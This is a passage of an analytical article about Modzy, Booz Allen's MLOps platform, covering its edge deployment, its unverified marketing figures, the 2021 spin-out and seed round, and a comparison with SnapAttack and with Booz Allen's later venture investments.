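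A more direct check is to have people label some of the new images and compare their answers with the model's. Modzy dismissed manual labelling as impractical for large datasets and self-defeating, since the model exists to save that work. This is a fair objection to labelling every image, but a random sample would be enough. If people check 200 images chosen at random from 100,000 and the model is right on 180, its accuracy on the whole set is probably between 86% and 94%. Modzy's result records have a place for up and down votes on each prediction. These could help, although the votes would not be a random sample if users vote only when they notice a mistake.

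Modzy suggested its own "retraining solution" as one remedy for harmful drift. Its public Python toolkit has commands for deployment, jobs and results but not for retraining. A later integration with Label Studio, a data-labelling tool, offered one way to retrain models.

### Closed and disconnected networks

An ordinary cloud AI service works only if the customer's data can reach the supplier's data centre. Secret government networks are cut off from the public internet, so both the models and the software that manages them must run inside those networks. Troops in the field may have only a weak link, or an enemy may jam it. Most commercial AI systems were not designed for such conditions, or for extreme temperatures and vibration, according to Washington Technology's opinion article *The edge is where military AI meets reality* (2026). CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*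 reports that drones in Ukraine carry software that lets them coordinate routes and strikes without a working link.

Modzy offered its platform both in the cloud and on customers' own servers. Carahsoft, which resells software to government, advertised it as "IL 6 authorization ready". Impact Level 6 is the US Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold secret information. The department would still have had to authorise the system.

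For devices in the field, an administrator creates a group with a shared configuration and a list of models, according to Modzy's *Device Groups*. When Modzy Edge starts on a device, it checks local storage for the models' containers and downloads any that are missing. Staff can therefore load the models onto a device at base before sending it somewhere without a network. Programs on the device call the models directly, with single inputs, batches or a stream.

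The design had limits. Each device runs every model assigned to its group, which could strain a small computer, so administrators have to choose models carefully. The documentation lists three places to store data and results but marks only local storage as working. A device exchanges a registration token with the central platform, so first-time setup appears to require a connection. The page gives no procedure for sending a device's records back to the central platform after it has been offline. Without one, an auditor at headquarters would not see what the model had done in the field, where its behaviour may matter most.

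Modzy also had competitors in this market. Amazon's cloud business had a tool for sending models to devices, described in AWS's *Deploy the Model Package Directly with SageMaker Edge Manager Deployment API*. By September 2025 the US Air Force was working with Google on a system cut off from outside networks, according to Najmi and Kobuke (2025), who work for Google. Modzy's advantage was probably limited to letting customers use the same packaging for models from many training tools and run them on hardware from many suppliers.

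### The figures behind the sales pitch

Modzy was meant to address the problem of machine learning models that are developed but never used. Its chief executive, Josh Sullivan, gave two figures for how common this is. The Consulting Report, without citing a study, attributes to him the claim that more than 90% of models never reach production. In Booz Allen's December 2021 announcement, he said that organisations never use "more than 50%" of the models they develop. The second figure is closer to the survey evidence on failed projects.

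Both figures lack a definition of what counts as a model. A data scientist who trains 20 versions of a building detector and deploys the best one has left 95% of them unused, though nothing has gone wrong. If the count includes only finished models that a customer is waiting for, an unused share of 50% would be a serious waste. Neither figure shows whether Modzy's customers did any better.

Modzy reported its most striking customer result in its own seed investment announcement, which citybiz reproduced. The company said its platform increased "critical intelligence analysis processing by 800%" at a US federal agency, using models that read scanned text, transcribe audio and translate. Taken literally, an 800% increase means nine times as much as before. Modzy did not name the agency, give a starting level or specify whether it counted documents, hours of audio or finished reports. An agency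 that had been translating by hand could easily get a ninefold increase from any competent translation software. In that case, most of the gain would come from the models, and the platform's contribution would depend on how much sooner it got them running. The announcement also gives no error rates, and faster processing is less useful if analysts have to correct more mistakes.

According to the same announcement, demand for the platform had grown 100-fold in two months. Modzy appears to have measured demand by the number of inferences, or single runs of a model. One customer could raise that number from 1,000 to 100,000 by submitting a large archive of photographs, so the growth figure is weak evidence of how many customers Modzy had or what they paid.

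The announcement's other examples were call-centre analysis, a search for copyrighted material in YouTube videos and a browser plug-in that warned of deepfakes, again with no named customers. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Modzy*, a directory entry, advertises deployment 15 times faster and cloud savings of "up to $800K", also without a comparison or a named customer. DMI's *ModelOps/MLOps Platform to Operationalize AI at Scale* reports that a joint entry from Modzy and DMI, a contractor, reached the top 15 in an AI competition run by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. This is a more independent sign of merit, although DMI is reporting its own result and the shortlisting was for a demonstration, not for measured results in daily use.

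### Prices and outside opinion

TrustRadius' *Modzy*, an undated listing, lists the Teams edition at $3.81 an hour and the Enterprise edition at $5,500 a month, or $66,000 a year. Enterprise with edge deployment had a negotiated price. A single Teams subscription running all month would cost about $2,800 if the hourly charge covers the whole service, but the listing does not define the hour.

Market research firms' comments on Modzy appeared largely in its own publicity. The January 2021 home page quoted two IDC analysts, Dave Schubmehl and Ritu Jyoti, who found the combination of operations software, governance and a marketplace "so intriguing". IDC had already supplied a favourable quotation for the launch. The page also offered a Forrester report on ModelOps as evidence of Modzy's value. It did not disclose whether Modzy had paid either firm, as software companies often do for research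 or the right to distribute it. Neither item on the page included test results.

Users have provided even less information. TrustRadius shows a score of 0.0 out of 10 because Modzy has no ratings there. G2's *Modzy Reviews* has no reviews, but it includes a description from the company that mentions unnamed Fortune 500 customers.

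## The 2021 spin-out and Booz Allen's move from services to products

On 9 December 2021, Booz Allen announced that it had moved Modzy into a new company, Modzy, Inc. The software and the AI specialists who worked on it moved to the new company, which Josh Sullivan led as chief executive. Booz Allen kept a minority stake but did not disclose its size or any financial terms (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2021).

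Frank DiGiammarino, who led Booz Allen's solutions and innovation strategy, told Washington Technology that demand for Modzy went far beyond the firm's core government clients. A separate company could find its own partners, customers and money. In the subtitle of its press release, Booz Allen likewise promised "new opportunities for investment, speed and scale". Neither DiGiammarino nor the release gave a sales figure or the number of commercial customers.

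Booz Allen had offered another reason three weeks earlier, when it spun out a cybersecurity product called SnapAttack. Susan Penfield, the chief innovation officer, said in *Booz Allen Spins Out SnapAttack™ to Standalone Company* that staff could "obtain an equity stake in the products they help build". That is hard to arrange inside the firm, which runs as a single profit centre with one bonus pool for its leaders, according to its annual report for the year to March 2022 (Booz Allen Hamilton, 2022). This structure encourages partners to share clients and staff, but someone who builds a successful product presumably gets only a small part of what it earns.

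### The seed round

Modzy announced in the undated statement that citybiz reproduced that it had closed a "late-stage seed" round. A seed round is usually a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to investors. The company planned to spend the money on winning customers, adding technology partners and attracting developers. It named four founders (Sullivan, Josh Elliot, Seth Clark and Kirsten Lloyd) but did not name any investors or give the amount raised. The statement refers to Modzy, Inc., so it probably dates from the spin-out or later.

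The size, date and source of Modzy's seed round are unconfirmed. BounceWatch, a company database, lists a $5 million round on 30 November 2021 with one unnamed investor. Employbl, another database, gives total funding of $5,001,000. The extra $1,000 matches a "pre-seed" round that BounceWatch dates to 4 November 2019, so the two databases probably draw on the same records. The pre-seed entry is hard to believe because Modzy launched that day as a Booz Allen product and had no shares of its own to sell. Neither database cites a securities filing.

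If the $5 million figure is right, it was a modest sum for a product that had been shown publicly for two years. In March 2022, Fortune (2022) reported a seed round of the same size for Modern Intelligence, a defence AI start-up that had worked in secret since late 2020. Employbl lists Modzy's staff at 20 to 50 but gives no date. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, a team of 25 would spend $5 million in a year. To cover that from sales, Modzy would have needed 76 customers paying the $66,000 a year listed for its Enterprise edition.

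### What became of the company

Modzy appeared on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new software, on 5 January 2022. It has two followers there, though large organisations rarely choose software through the site.

On 9 November 2022, the chipmaker Intel announced that Modzy would join a 12-week programme in Boston for early-stage start-ups. Intel Ignite (2022), which runs the programme, had considered more than 500 companies, examined 60 closely and chosen ten. Modzy's selection is the best outside evidence that its technology had promise, but it also shows that Intel still regarded the company as early-stage three years after the product's launch. BounceWatch classes Intel's support as "non-equity assistance", so it was not an investment.

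Intel described Modzy's software as a way to run models "anywhere, from the enterprise to the edge". Modzy's public code collection has 45 projects, including one that runs a model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, another that detects defects in images, and a third that accompanies a talk on running large language models across edge devices and the cloud. The third project suggests that the company was trying to adapt to its customers' growing use of large language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many organisations began sending their requests to one large model run by its supplier. These organisations had fewer models of their own to package and deploy, which may have reduced demand for Modzy.

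BounceWatch lists only two employees. If that number is more recent than Employbl's, the company had shrunk drastically, but both are undated and such databases are often wrong about small firms. Clark, Modzy's former head of product, was at the data-management company Collibra by 2025. His speaker biography, Product-Led Alliance's *Seth Clark*, describes his Modzy job in the past tense, but he could have left whether or not the company was failing.

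Modzy's last dated sign of activity is from September 2023, when it was a partner of an edge AI industry summit. Its status since then is unclear. Neither Modzy nor Booz Allen appears to have announced a sale or closure. Employbl lists the company as not acquired, but the entry is undated.

### Did Modzy outgrow its parent?

The Consulting Report saw the Modzy and SnapAttack spin-outs as a sign that Booz Allen's spending on innovation was producing results. A less flattering explanation is that a services firm had built a product it could not fund or sell well, and a spin-out was a graceful way to give it up.

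Booz Allen could have funded Modzy itself. In the year of the spin-out, the firm spent $780 million on acquisitions and $419 million on share buybacks, and ended the year with $696 million in cash, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *Form 8-K* (2022). $5 million was less than five days of buybacks at that year's average rate.

But the firm could make better use of the money by hiring more consultants. It had a $29.2 billion backlog, of which $3.7 billion was funded. A consultant who joins a funded contract brings in revenue almost immediately, while a software salesperson may need many months to close a first deal.

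Selling Modzy was harder. US government agencies were the final clients for 97% of Booz Allen's revenue that year. Commercial clients, who bought cybersecurity consulting, incident response and managed services, brought in $216.3 million, or 2.6%. Booz Allen had given up its old commercial and international consulting business in 2008, so it had few people who could sell an AI platform to a bank or a manufacturer.

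The flattering and unflattering accounts agree that Booz Allen was the wrong owner if Modzy's best prospects were outside government. They disagree about how many of those prospects would have paid. DiGiammarino's claim of wide demand would be more convincing if a large investment round or named commercial customers had followed, but there is no public evidence of either.

The retained stake is weak evidence for either account. Keeping it would make sense even if Booz Allen thought success unlikely, because the firm could share in any success without paying for further development. The stake was also probably worth little to Booz Allen. Seed investors often receive about a fifth of a start-up. If $5 million bought a fifth of Modzy, the whole company was worth $25 million and any minority stake was worth less than $12.5 million, compared with Booz Allen's net income of $467 million that year.

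The firm's accounts allow a rough check on that estimate. When a company gives up control of a business but keeps a stake, it records a gain or loss equal to what it received, plus the value of the stake, minus the business's book value. Booz Allen reported a combined gain of $12.8 million on its earlier stake in Tracepoint, a cybersecurity firm it went on to buy, and on the sale or transfer of control over "a certain product offering" between October and December 2021. Booz Allen did not name the product, but SnapAttack and Modzy both left the firm that quarter. Whichever it was, the gain on it was less than $12.8 million. The product may have been worth somewhat more if Booz Allen had recorded part of its development cost as an asset.

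On balance, Modzy appears to have been a product with some technical merit whose owner, Booz Allen, could not reach its intended buyers. The evidence does not show that it would have done better with a different owner. After the spin-out, Modzy had to compete on a small budget with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sold similar tools to customers who already used their clouds.

### SnapAttack's different ending

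In the same quarter as Modzy, Booz Allen also spun out SnapAttack, whose software helps security teams write and test rules for detecting hackers.

| | SnapAttack | Modzy |
|---|---|---|
| Spin-out announced | 15 November 2021 | 9 December 2021 |
| Booz Allen's stake | "Significant" minority | Minority |
| Outside investors named | Volition Capital and Strategic Cyber Ventures | None |
| Initial funding | $8 million | $5 million (unconfirmed) |
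| Booz Allen's announced role in sales | Main sales channel to federal clients | None |
| Outcome | Cisco bought it in January 2025 | Unknown |

The Consulting Report called both stakes significant, but Booz Allen used that word only for SnapAttack.

The sales agreement may have mattered more than the extra $3 million. Booz Allen would offer SnapAttack to the agencies it already served, so the new company could concentrate on commercial buyers. Booz Allen announced no such agreement for Modzy. It may have made one privately, but with a public agreement, investors and customers could also have seen that Booz Allen still believed in the product.

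SnapAttack was also easier to sell. The networking company Cisco owned Splunk, whose software collects and searches security records. According to Cisco (2025), SnapAttack helped customers move their detection rules to Splunk from competing products, which gave Cisco a direct way to win business from rivals. Modzy appealed to customers mainly because it worked with models and hardware from many suppliers, but a large cloud company has less reason to buy a product that helps customers use its competitors' products.

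The $8 million appears to be the only money SnapAttack raised, as Kovacs reported in *Cisco to Acquire Threat Detection Company SnapAttack*. Cisco did not disclose the price, so outsiders cannot tell whether Booz Allen made a good return. Even so, the sale shows that Booz Allen could develop a product that a large technology company wanted.

### McKinsey goes the other way

In January 2023, thirteen months after Booz Allen gave up control of Modzy, the consulting firm McKinsey bought Iguazio, an Israeli company founded in 2014. Iguazio sold an MLOps platform that addressed much the same problem as Modzy, getting models into use. McKinsey made the company part of QuantumBlack, its AI consulting arm.

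Iguazio's software could be worth the purchase price to McKinsey even without further licence sales, because QuantumBlack's consultants could use it to finish client projects faster. McKinsey also had the large commercial clients that Booz Allen lacked. The purchase is therefore evidence that a consulting firm can use such a platform, but little evidence of whether one can build a software business.

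Booz Allen could have used Modzy in the same way, but it had less reason to because of its contracts. In the year of the spin-out, 78% of its revenue came from contracts that repay costs or pay by the hour. If a platform let a team deploy a model in 600 hours instead of 1,000, Booz Allen would bill $90,000 instead of $150,000 at a rate of $150 an hour. Under a fixed price it would keep the saving, but fixed-price work brought in only the other 22% of revenue. Booz Allen still had some incentive to work faster, since doing so can help a firm win its next contract.

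### From owner to investor

Within months of the spin-out, Booz Allen announced investments in two other AI companies, Synthetaic and Reveal Technology. Its cash-flow statement for the year includes $7 million for "cost method investments", an accounting category for stakes too small to give the investor much influence. The firm did not break the sum down by company.

In 2022 Booz Allen set up a $100 million venture capital arm, Booz Allen Ventures. The arm had made seven investments by the time it backed Second Front Systems, whose Game Warden platform helps software companies get their products onto government networks (citybiz). Tyler Sweatt, Second Front's chief executive, said Booz Allen's customers and knowledge of government programmes would help the company expand quickly.

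This arrangement avoids several difficulties Modzy faced inside the firm. Other investors pay most of the development costs. The developers own shares and work for a company whose only business is its product. Booz Allen contributes its access to agencies and can charge for integrating the start-up's product into their systems. In return, it gives up control and most of any profit from the product.

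Later investments moved towards robots and other autonomous machines:

- **Scout AI** is developing a model called Fury to control military robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Booz Allen Ventures joined its $15 million seed round, according to Lowenstein Sandler, the start-up's law firm.
- **NODA AI** makes software that lets military operators direct autonomous systems from different suppliers together.
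- **Ulysses** builds low-cost robotic vessels that work on and under the water.

Booz Allen Hamilton announced its investments in NODA and Ulysses in the first half of 2026. NODA, an outside company, is building a common layer over products from many suppliers, similar to what Booz Allen once planned for Modzy. Booz Allen said its stake in Ulysses would improve its ability to deliver "integrated maritime solutions", so it also expected the investment to help sell its own work.

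Around January 2026, Booz Allen announced a partnership with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to bring new technology to governments. In October 2026, Booz Allen hired Michael Brasseur, a Navy veteran who had been the first commander of a unit working with maritime robots and AI. His job includes shaping what the company calls its "defense technology business".

### How much of the revenue comes from products

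In its 2022 annual report, Booz Allen said it wanted to have a portfolio of large "mission and technology businesses" by 2030 and planned to create more reusable intellectual property. But the report does not list product revenue separately. It divides revenue by type of client and contract, and attributes substantially all of it to services.

Revenue per consultant is an indirect measure of the move to products, because it should rise as licence income grows. Between March 2020 and March 2022, Booz Allen's annual revenue, excluding subcontractors and other billed expenses, rose by 14% to $5.9 billion, and the number of consultants rose by 9% to about 26,300. Revenue per consultant therefore rose by 5%, from $213,000 to $224,000, while US consumer prices rose by about 11%. Product sales were too small to have a visible effect over this period, which covers most of Modzy's time inside the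 firm.

The venture arm is small by the same standard, since $100 million is 1.2% of the firm's total revenue for that year. Around the time of the Andreessen Horowitz partnership, Booz Allen won a single $99 million contract to put 5G networks on US Navy ships. The announcement called the firm an "advanced technology company", but the Navy was paying it to engineer, install and maintain the networks.
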